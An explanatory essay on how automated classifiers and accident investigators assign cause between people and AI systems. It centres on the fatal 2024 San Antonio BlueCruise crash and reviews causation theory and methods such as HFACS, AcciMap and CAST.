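# How automated classifiers assign blame when people and AI systems fail together

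## What is a joint failure, and who labels its cause?

Several organisations keep public databases of accidents and other harms involving artificial intelligence (AI), and some now use language models to sort the reports. The model assigns each event categories from a list, which may include a cause label that records what caused the harm. Researchers and policymakers then count the labels to learn how often AI systems cause harm and how often the people using them do. Choosing a cause label is easy enough when only one thing went wrong, but much harder for a joint failure, meaning a harmful event in which a person's lapse and an AI system's limit or error both played a part. A fatal car crash in Texas in 2024 is a well-documented example.

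### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. Its driver had switched on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. The Ford hit the back of a 1999 Honda CR-V that was stationary in the same lane. It was going 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and neither its driver nor its software had braked or steered away. The Honda's driver died and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. The fullest account is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

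BlueCruise is a partial automation system that steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes, and the system alerts them if they look away for five continuous seconds. Looking back at the road for at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

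The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the console screen. He got two alerts to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds, his eyes went back and forth between the console and the windshield. The factual part of the NTSB report puts his forward glances in those seconds at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, while the analysis gives about 1 second. The monitoring software still classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further alert. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

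The NTSB thought an attentive driver would have had adequate opportunity to see the Honda and at least start to evade it. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had come upon the same stationary car and changed lanes in time.

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it worried that the sensors would mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car and make the vehicle brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual warns about the cruise control's limits but does not specifically mention this one. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, was on but never activated. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary target with enough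 confidence to brake at high speed at night. How the sensors interpreted the Honda is unknown, because the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash.

A third party, the Honda's driver, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication. The NTSB could not determine why his car had stopped in the middle of a highway, but thought alcohol could have contributed.

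### Two verdicts

The NTSB's accident reports rank each cause as either a probable cause or a lesser contributing factor. Here, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary Honda because he was distracted, likely by the navigation display. The NTSB attributed his distraction to disengagement and to overreliance, which means trusting a system beyond its abilities and therefore failing to monitor it. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda was a contributing factor, as was the Honda's position in the lane.

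A language model wrote the other verdict, which appears in *NTSB Investigates Fatal Ford BlueCruise AI Crashes*. This is an entry in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The entry covers the San Antonio crash and a similar one in Philadelphia eight days later. According to its explanation, the AI system's failure to act, with no braking or steering, "directly led to these harms". The summary above the explanation mentions that US agencies are investigating driver distraction, but distraction is not part of the reasoning. The OECD states that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

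One verdict starts with the driver and the other with the car, but both can be right because they answer different questions. The NTSB investigated what caused the crash, to help prevent another. The monitor records whether an event counts as an AI incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. A system that contributed to a death meets that definition whatever the driver was doing, so the NTSB's own finding about the car would be enough to include the San Antonio crash in the monitor.

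Still, the model wrote "directly" when "indirectly" would have been enough to answer the question. It also attributed the deaths to the system's "use and malfunction", but "malfunction" is a doubtful word. At 74.7 mph the cruise control was not supposed to slow for a stationary car, and the NTSB judged that the conditions were likely outside the capabilities of the emergency braking. The definition of a joint failure has to include limits as well as errors, because a system can work as its makers intended and still be unable to handle the situation.

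NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wants to know whether these cars have a defect. Its investigators confirmed from the vehicles' data recorders that neither the driver nor BlueCruise slowed the car in either crash. The organisations do not dispute what happened in the final seconds, but each wanted to know something different about it.

The driver's lapse and the machine's limit were connected in this crash. The driver relied too much on the system and stopped watching because it appeared to be doing the driving. The car had a device meant to catch this lapse, but the NTSB found that it did not effectively counter distraction, because brief glances at the road reset its timer. The machine therefore fell short in monitoring both the road and the driver. Of these two shortcomings, only the first is listed among the contributing factors for San Antonio. The second is in the report's findings,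 so a reader who looks only at the statement of cause will miss it.

### Who attaches the labels

To turn accounts like this into statistics, a coder labels them using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories with definitions. The coder can be a person or a classifier, a program that processes a report and chooses labels. Most of the classifiers relevant here are prompted language models, which are general-purpose models given the taxonomy, the report, and written instructions.

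Much of the raw material comes from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use, much as aviation authorities collect reports of accidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the database. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to include. The work depends on a few people. The lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents, and the next named person on the list has contributed 93. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a summary of recent additions, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incidents from May through July 2026.

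The OECD monitor draws on a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. It does not yet take submissions from the public. About 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. A small language model removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. Another model then writes the title, summary and other details from three of the news articles. The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

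The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language-model pipeline to label each one by risk, cause, harm and severity. According to the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker relies on this automated classification instead of manual review. One of the cause labels, Entity, identifies the main cause as Human, AI or Other, so San Antonio would have to be assigned one of these three values.

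In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, gives two reasons for using language models to classify incidents. First, as more people use more AI systems, reports could increase dramatically, and a handful of editors could not read and code them all. Second, taxonomies change, and different databases have used different ones, so their figures cannot be combined. When researchers adopt a new scheme, human coders would have to go back through every old report, whereas a program can process the whole collection again. The OECD is reprocessing the incidents it collected before November 2024, when it changed its method.

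Both reasons seem good to me as far as they go, but Mylius attached the condition that the quality of the analysis be acceptable.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative likewise asks readers to treat patterns in the tracker's data as indicative. A drawback of relabelling all the records with a model is that a questionable instruction affects every one of them, whereas a human coder's odd habit affects only the records that person codes.

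### Why a cause label sounds like blame

A cause is something that helped bring about the harm. Responsibility is a duty, such as the driver's duty to watch the road or the manufacturer's duty to build a safe car. Blame is the judgement that someone failed to meet a duty and deserves criticism for it. Legal liability is an obligation under the law to pay for the harm or face some other penalty.

A driver can help cause a crash without being to blame for it. If the Honda's driver had been sober and his car had broken down, it would have been just as much in the way, and so just as much a cause of the crash, but few people would blame him.

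The NTSB distinguishes cause from blame. Its report ends with a statement that the agency does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. The probable cause it chose also did not determine who should make changes. The NTSB listed the driver's failure to respond first in its statement of cause, but it addressed all six new recommendations to Ford and the federal authorities.

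Readers and journalists tend to lose this distinction quickly. In July 2026 the NTSB released information about a different crash, in Katy, Texas, where a Tesla had hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The investigators described what happened in the car, reporting that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the self-driving feature. The headline of AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) turned this into a statement about blame, and the summary published with the story went further, saying that investigators say the driver "is to blame".

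Part of the problem is that "responsible for" has two meanings. It can mean that something produced an outcome, as when ice is responsible for a fall, or that someone must answer for it. Mylius describes the Entity label as the "entity responsible for the risk", which a reader could take in either sense.

Another difficulty with the San Antonio verdicts is that both name omissions, the driver's failure to respond and the system's failure to act. Many other people and devices also did nothing to prevent the crash, so a statement of cause that singles out one omission already assumes whose job it was to act. With partial automation, watching the road is the driver's job, which probably helps explain why the NTSB's account puts the driver first.

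Shorter accounts of a joint failure leave out more of its causes. The NTSB (2026) mentions only overreliance in the headline of its press release, but in the text it also criticises the driver monitoring, Ford's implementation of BlueCruise and the lack of federal standards. The NTSB used three sentences to state the cause of the San Antonio crash, and mentioned the driver, the car and a stopped Honda, but the Entity label has room for only one word. If that word is Human, someone who sees it in a table can't tell that the NTSB mentioned the car in its second sentence.

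## What does it mean to say that the person or the machine caused it?

Anyone who has to pick Human or AI for the San Antonio crash needs some idea of what a cause is. Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which says that an event is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. We can apply this test to a joint failure by simplifying the crash so that only two things matter, whether the driver brakes in time and whether the car's system does. The Ford then hits the Honda only if neither brakes in time.

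If the driver had braked, there would have been no crash, whatever the system did. If the system had braked, there would have been no crash either, even with the driver looking at the console. Each omission is therefore a but-for cause. The test cannot rank them, and the simplified crash gives no basis for ranking them, because you could swap "driver" and "system" without changing anything else.

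For the real crash, the NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph and braking hard from 146 feet away would still hit a stationary vehicle, but at about 39 mph. The risk of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower one. If the Ford had braked like that, it would still have crashed, but the Honda's driver would probably have lived. The system's failure to brake could therefore be a but-for cause of the death but not of the crash.

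The test also counts far too many things as causes. The Ford's driver would not have hit the Honda if he had stayed at home instead of driving to Houston, but knowing that doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash.

### When either failure would have been enough

In a different case, a car is parked facing a wall. Its driver presses the accelerator by mistake at the same instant that a software fault sets the motor to full power. Either error alone would have sent the car into the wall, so removing just one would not have prevented the crash. Neither error is therefore a but-for cause, which seems to leave the crash with no cause at all.

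The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation (what caused one particular event, rather than what generally causes events of that kind) that handles such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions. All three describe a situation using variables and equations that link them. For the simplified San Antonio crash, the equation is "crash = driver fails AND system fails". The equation for the wall has OR instead of AND.

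A factor is then an actual cause of a harm if both happened and if, under some permitted supposition about the other variables, the harm depends on the factor in the but-for sense. The stated cause must also include nothing unnecessary. If dropping a match was enough to start a forest fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire. In the crash at the wall, if the driver had not touched the pedal, the crash would have depended on the software fault, so the fault is a cause. By the same reasoning, the driver's mistake is also a cause.

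Such suppositions need limits. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If we may suppose that Suzy had not thrown, Billy's throw looks like a cause, although his rock hit nothing. The earlier versions of the definition block this with an extra condition. In 2015 Halpern replaced that condition with a simpler rule, under which we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were but may not change them. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is the cause.

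The stricter rule changes the answer for the wall. We can no longer suppose that the driver had left the pedal alone, so the cause is the two errors together, and each is only part of it. For San Antonio, both omissions are causes under all three versions, because anything that passes the but-for test also meets their conditions.

The versions also disagree in other cases. Suppose that company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 rule only A is a cause, while under the earlier ones B may also be a cause, depending on whether A could have dumped some smaller amount. Halpern does not think the right answer is clear, and knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is correct.

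Every verdict also depends on the choice of variables and equations. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a review aimed partly at lawyers, Halpern (2014) counts this as an advantage, because people who disagree about causes can argue instead about which model describes the world better. But a coder who leaves something out of the model, such as the Honda's position in the lane, can never find that it was a cause.

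### How much of a cause?

So far, a factor either is a cause or is not. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

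In the simplified San Antonio crash, the driver's braking would make the difference with no other change, so k is 0 and the driver's degree of responsibility is 1. The system's is also 1, for the same reason. At the wall, the software fault would make the difference only if the driver's foot were off the pedal. That is one change, so k is 1, and the fault and the driver's mistake each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

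These numbers add up to 2 for San Antonio and to 1 for the wall, so they are not shares. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the measure predicted people's ratings of the players in a group game better than a simple counterfactual model did. American tort law, by contrast, often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because there was another. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time and either would have broken it, each thrower has degree 1/2, but under that rule the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay.

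The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does produce shares. It adds the failures one at a time in every possible order, assigns the harm in each order to the failure that brings it about, and averages the results. In the San Antonio case, if the driver's failure comes first, there is no crash until the system's failure is added, so the system is assigned all of the harm. In the other order, the driver is assigned all of it, so the average is 1/2 each. In the wall case, whichever error comes first does the damage, and the average is again 1/2 each.

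| | Simplified San Antonio crash (takes both failures) | Car and wall (either error is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | Both | Neither |
| Actual causes, 2015 version | Both | Only the two together |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Shapley shares always add up to the whole harm, which suits statistics, but they hide the difference between these two situations. They also depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose a better driver monitor would have brought the driver's eyes back to the road in time, which is plausible, though the NTSB did not conclude this. The crash then required three failures: the driver's, the monitor's and the braking system's. Each gets 1/3, and the machine's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the analyst listed two of its parts separately. The degree of responsibility stays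 at 1 for all three.

Weighting the factors does not help much. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses because one person has left 900 pounds of garbage on it and another has left 100. They propose weights to assign the first person more responsibility. But removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so by their formula k is 0 and both people get 1, with or without weights. (They give 1/2 each, which looks like a slip.) Weights would leave the San Antonio figures at 1 and 1 for the same reason.

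Their separate measure, degree of blame, averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A driver who was certain that his car would brake for any obstacle would have a degree of blame of 0 based on his own beliefs, but a higher one based on the beliefs he should have had. The Ford's driver probably can't use this excuse, because he had driven the car for more than 11,000 miles and the NTSB thought he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do.

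### What breaks the tie

This arithmetic favours neither the driver nor the car, yet most people who read about a crash identify a main cause. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that causation must involve more than equations, and added assumptions about what normally happens.

In an example from the 2014 review, a patient stays ill because nobody gave him his medicine. Any of the hospital's 100 doctors could have done so, and all 100 omissions pass the but-for test, but only one doctor was assigned to him. Halpern therefore ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, and counts an omission as a cause only if the world without it is at least as normal as the real one. Only the assigned doctor's omission meets this condition, because it is normal for that doctor to treat the patient and unusual for any of the other 99 to do so.

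The Ford's driver is like the assigned doctor. Watching the road was his job, so a world in which he brakes is more normal than what happened. A world in which the cruise control brakes for a stationary car at 74.7 mph is less normal, because Ford designed it not to. By that ranking, the driver's failure to brake is a cause and the cruise control's is not. Automatic emergency braking is harder to rank, because the owner's manual describes it as working up to the car's maximum speed, but less well at night, and the NTSB found it unclear whether anyone should have expected it to help.

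Norms can change while the physics stays the same. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a crash. It can count as a cause of death if it fell short of the legal standard, but if it met the standard, people blame the circumstances. Emergency braking will soon have a similar standard. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to activate their brakes for a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 90.1 mph, both by day and at night. If a 2030 model failed to brake in the same situation as the car in San Antonio, the equations would be the same, but the car's failure would now be abnormal too.

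Halpern raises the worry that this gives the modeller too much freedom, since anyone can get rid of an unwelcome cause by declaring the right worlds abnormal. Halpern replies that psychologists know a fair amount about what people treat as normal, including what happens often, what is morally right and what follows an agreed convention. That narrows the choice, but these standards can conflict. For example, inattention under automation breaks the rules but is very common. In a study that the NTSB cites, drivers using partial automation that requires hands on the wheel got a warning every 3.2 miles, on average, for letting go.

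*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) treats responsibility as requiring causation but also depending on other factors, including obligation (a duty to prevent the outcome) and controllability (the practical capacity to prevent it). In San Antonio, both factors suggest the driver was responsible, because the driver had the duty and enough time to prevent the crash, while the situation was likely beyond the capabilities of the collision-avoidance systems. The main safety-rating organisations had tested automatic braking against stopped cars only at speeds up to about 50 mph.

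But incapacity is an odd excuse for a product. A car with no sensors could not have prevented anything, yet nobody would conclude that the least capable systems cause the fewest crashes. Incapacity excuses how the machine performed that night, but not the people who decided years earlier what it would be able to do.

The automation may also have contributed to the driver's lapse. The NTSB describes how drivers learn to trust a system on easy stretches, such as a straight road with little traffic, and stop watching, although the system will eventually fail. It cites research in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a later system, which steered continuously for longer, than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. If the automation made the driver less attentive, it contributed to the crash in two ways, by not braking and by making the driver less likely to brake.

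Still, a chain of plausible links is not enough, because on Halpern's account A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. The Ford's driver was looking for directions to a charging station, and might have stared at the screen for just as long without BlueCruise. If so, BlueCruise did not cause the crash by making him inattentive, even if it makes drivers less attentive in general.

Lawyers sometimes stop treating an earlier act as a cause of harm when another person later intervenes deliberately. If Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is still a cause of the fire, but she is not if Bob does it maliciously. A distracted driver is much more like the careless Bob, so his lapse would not stop the designers from being a cause too.

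### A rule for people working with AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that methods based on Shapley values and actual causation tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. They also think an AI system's responsibility should depend on both its actual effect and the standard it ought to meet.

Their own rule applies to systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. For each error, they ask whether a person working alone would have made it too. If not, the error was avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible. If the person would have made the same error, it was inevitable, and the person is responsible if the AI flagged the case. If the AI did not flag it, the AI and the designer are responsible.

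One test of this method used a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a second, stronger neural network in place of the person. The system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The simulated person was therefore responsible for only 2 of the 158. Because the network could not get bored or trust the AI too much, the test provides little evidence about overreliance.

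The 83 unflagged errors are the most debatable cases. Flagging them would have changed nothing, so the failure to flag was not a but-for cause of any of them. Qi and colleagues admit that counting this failure against the AI may seem counterintuitive, but defend it by arguing that an AI should always consider asking for help. They leave sequences of decisions to future work, which is a serious gap for driving.

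The rule can still be applied to the San Antonio crash. BlueCruise gave two alerts, both about the driver's eyes, and never flagged the Honda. If the driver would have seen the Honda in an ordinary car, the crash was avoidable, and the rule assigns responsibility to the AI and its designers. If he would have missed it anyway, the crash was inevitable but unflagged, and the rule still assigns responsibility to them. The rule cannot make this driver responsible because it assumes a person who steps in when asked, whereas a BlueCruise driver has to watch the road whether or not the car asks.

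## How do accident investigators divide causes between people and systems?

The definitions of causation in the last section assume that the relevant factors are already listed. Accident investigators have to draw up that list from wreckage, data recorders and interviews, and their method affects what they include. Leveson (2004), an engineer at MIT, wrote that accident models may act as a filter, influencing both the data that investigators collect and the factors they identify as causes. Investigators using four different methods would record the San Antonio crash quite differently.

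### The NTSB's ranking

The NTSB rules out the factors it can. In San Antonio, these were the weather, the highway, both drivers' licensing, the mechanical condition of the Ford, and its driver's intoxication and experience with the car. The agency reconstructed the crash from the remaining evidence and listed its conclusions as numbered findings, 20 for San Antonio and Philadelphia together. Its statements of cause include only some of these findings, which it ranks as probable cause or contributing factors.

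In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired by alcohol, probably looking at her phone, and doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB listed Ford's inadequate integration of its speed management with BlueCruise, which allowed the car to go that fast, among the contributing factors. A statement of cause can therefore include a manufacturer's design decision. The San Antonio statement, by contrast, mentions what the car was unable to do, but not the decisions at Ford behind it. Neither statement mentions the lack of federal guidance for partial automation, which is the last of the 20 findings and which the agency blamed for "safety-critical design gaps".

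The top-ranked cause is also fairly predictable. In every earlier partial-automation crash the NTSB had investigated, the probable cause included a driver's inattention or distraction due to overreliance on the automation. A database that copied only the probable causes would record this for each crash but leave out the changes the agency has been asking carmakers and regulators to make since 2017.

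### HFACS: sorting causes into categories

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a taxonomy of human error that Wiegmann and Shappell developed from the work of the psychologist James Reason. Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's mistake just before a crash. Others are latent failures, such as poor training, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

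Reason did not specify what the holes in his model were, which made it hard to use in real investigations. HFACS defines the holes as 19 categories in four tiers. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) describes these categories in detail. A coder breaks an accident report into separate causal factors and assigns each to a category.

| Tier | Categories | San Antonio |
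|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | The driver did not respond to the Honda |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical and technological environment; adverse mental state, adverse physiological state, physical or mental limitations; communication and planning, fitness for duty | Distraction and complacency; the design of the driver monitor; the Honda driver's drinking |
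| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; inappropriate planned operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | Nothing obvious |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process | Ford's design decisions, at a stretch |

The driver's lapse looks most like a skill-based error, which covers failures of attention during routine tasks. But a coder could also call it a routine violation, meaning a habitual departure from the rules that the authorities tolerate. Ford's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, so any look at the console breaks that rule. NHTSA's guidelines for designing in-car devices, on the other hand, recommend a maximum of 2 seconds for a single glance away from the road. According to the NTSB, the driver's last three looks at the console took 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. (The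 earlier ones that set off the alerts lasted at least 5 seconds.)

Distraction and complacency are easier to classify because both are standard examples of an adverse mental state. The driver monitor belongs under technological environment, which includes the design of equipment and how people interact with it.

The two upper tiers are meant for workplaces. A pilot has a supervisor and an airline, but the Ford's driver was on his way home from visiting a friend, and the nearest equivalent to supervision was the camera on the steering column. Ford's decisions could be classed under organisational process, although the driver did not work for Ford. The basic version has no category for the missing federal rules, but a version for the mining industry adds a fifth tier, outside factors, which includes legal and governmental influences.

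The car's failure to brake does not fit HFACS well either. HFACS classifies human error, so it puts the person at the centre of a joint failure before anyone has looked at the evidence, and it treats a machine mainly as part of the setting in which that person acted unsafely. That suits the driver monitor, which let the driver keep looking away. But the failure to brake for the Honda was a second failure alongside the driver's, not a reason for his lapse, so "technological environment" is only the nearest category.

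Coders often have little to put in the upper tiers, even for workplace accidents, because, according to Ergai, investigators seldom look into supervision and organisation. An empty upper tier can therefore mean either that management did nothing wrong or that nobody checked. Ergai reports a very different pattern in an analysis of Norwegian offshore oil and gas accidents, where 74% had at least one organisational factor and only 4% had an unsafe act. (The figures for the four tiers add up to exactly 100%, so they may be shares of all factors rather than of accidents.)

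### AcciMap: drawing causes across levels

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that safety depends on people at many levels, from the workers who handle a hazardous process up through managers, companies and regulators to the government. Laws, policies and plans pass down through these levels, and reports of what happens pass back up. Accidents become likely when people at different levels each save money or effort in ways that seem reasonable from their own position.

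Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks routinely carried excess loads, and there were too many passengers. Others had moved the ship to a port with a different berth, and managers were pressing the crew for time. The people making these decisions worked in different departments and companies and could not see the combined effect. Each decision reduced the margin for error, until a single act could trigger the disaster.

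Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) developed these ideas further in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, into a method called AcciMap. An analyst lists the contributory factors, places each at a level, and draws lines between the ones that influenced each other. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes an experiment in which safety practitioners used AcciMap to analyze a 2018 crash in Arizona, where an Uber automated vehicle killed a pedestrian. The researchers gave them 37 factors to arrange on eight levels, whereas in a real investigation the analyst would also have to find the factors.

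A map of the San Antonio crash would have the stationary Honda and the car that did not brake at the bottom, with the two drivers just above. Ford would be above the drivers, for its design of the cruise control and the easily reset attention timer.

Regulators and standards bodies are at the level above Ford. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, to work together on performance standards for driver monitors. Five years later, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE lacked interest and that its own research was continuing. The US Department of Transportation, at the top, has issued four versions of its automated vehicle policy, all about higher levels of automation than BlueCruise.

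One line on this map would run from the missing standard to Ford's choice of timer, then to the absence of an alert in the last five seconds, and finally to the driver who kept looking at the console. There is some evidence for this connection. To get a top rating from Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, a monitor must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and its count resets only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a monitor built to the European criteria would probably have classed him as distracted. But he had already had two alerts in that half minute and gone back to looking at the console, so another alert might not have saved the Honda's driver.

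It would be a mistake, though, to draw a line from the crash to NHTSA's missed deadline for requiring technology against impaired driving in new cars. Congress had set the deadline, and the NTSB criticised NHTSA for missing it, but the very drunk driver's Honda dated from 1999, so a rule for new cars would not have affected it. An AcciMap can easily turn into a list of everything wrong with road safety, and its lines do not show how strong the evidence for each link is.

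### STAMP and CAST: asking which controls were inadequate

Leveson thinks chains of events explain accidents well when a physical part has failed, but are not enough for newer technology. She explains in the *STPA Handbook* that an accident can also come from unsafe interactions between parts that all worked. For example, the cruise control in San Antonio did what Ford had designed it to do.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents Leveson's alternative, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). STAMP treats safety as a matter of control, and the controls include training, company policy and regulations as well as brakes and software. In this model, an accident happens when the controls do not keep the system within safe limits. Investigators apply STAMP to past accidents through a procedure called Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST).

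The analyst starts with the hazard. In an assignment from MIT OpenCourseWare, students must describe the hazard as a state of the whole system, not the behaviour of one component. For San Antonio, "a car is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop" would qualify, but "the driver is distracted" would not. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, including each controller's responsibilities, available actions and feedback.

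According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst identifies each controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context that explains those actions, and any flaw in its mental model (its picture of the situation). The notes tell students to move from "who" to "why".

The driver was responsible for watching the road, and his unsafe action was to keep looking at the console and not brake. The context was that he was following directions, and with little traffic late in the evening he had no reason to expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people briefly watched driving scenes and missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard. The driver's mental model was probably that the road was clear and the car could handle it, but this is a guess, because he declined through his attorney to be interviewed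 by the NTSB. He had told Ford that he did not recall any alerts.

The monitor was responsible for noticing when the driver stopped watching. Its unsafe action was to give no alert in the last five seconds. Here the flaw in its model is documented, as the software had classed the driver as attentive. An analyst can therefore describe the failures of the driver and the software in the same terms, which HFACS does not allow.

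CAST is also good at showing missing feedback. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum that Ford staff monitored. The car could send data to Ford wirelessly, but not whether its airbags had gone off. NHTSA relies on carmakers to report crashes involving partial automation. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents and Ford reported 35, a difference that the NTSB thought was too large to be explained by the cars alone. Ford and NHTSA were both responsible for the safety of a system whose crashes they might never hear about. This missing feedback did not directly cause the Ford to hit the Honda, and an investigator who looks only for the events leading up to a crash would probably miss it.

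The analyst also has to explain why Ford's decisions made sense to Ford. Needless braking in traffic is dangerous, and an investigator who ignored that might recommend a change that caused other crashes. But explaining a decision does not make it a good one. Ford could have left the cruise control as it was and still built a stricter driver monitor.

### Is "human error" an answer?

*The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (Dekker, 2017) contrasts an old view, that human error causes accidents, with a new view, that human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system. In the new view, an investigator who finds that a driver looked away still has to work out why looking away made sense to the driver at the time. Leveson likewise wants models that go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors in an accident, including social and organisational ones.

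Rasmussen explains why investigators so often attribute an accident to a person and look no further. The people who write instructions cannot foresee every situation, so nobody follows the rules exactly, and civil servants can even strike by following them exactly. After an accident, it is easy to find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally does. Rasmussen was therefore not surprised that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases.

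Dekker has also criticised HFACS specifically. According to Ergai, he objects that the taxonomy does not explain why an operator made an error and only moves the error higher up the organisation. A label such as "inadequate supervision" still describes somebody's failing. Ergai replies that researchers have since found statistical links between the tiers. Li and Harris, for example, analysed 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and traced paths from poor decisions at the top, through supervision and preconditions, to pilots' errors. This answers only part of the objection, because the links are between labels that depend on what investigators chose to write down, and they cannot explain why a particular pilot made a particular mistake.

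The better argument for categories is that they let people count problems across incidents. An analysis of one crash, however good, cannot show whether the same problem keeps occurring. In most of the industries that Ergai reviews, skill-based errors were the most common unsafe acts, but in construction the most common were violations, such as misusing protective equipment. This matters to managers because reminders and better checklists may help people who forget a step, but not people who have decided to leave their harness off. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) calls for companies to share what they learn from incidents and for thematic analysis of those lessons across the industry. That analysis would be hard to do with a thousand AcciMaps, because each has its own factors and wording.

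Critics of categories cannot claim that their own methods are objective. *The imperfections of accident analysis* (Hollnagel and Macleod, 2019) describes determining a cause as a social and psychological process that can never be completely free of bias. This applies to CAST and AcciMap too, since somebody has to decide which controllers and factors to include. Anyone who wants to add up the results also needs to know how consistently trained people make these decisions.

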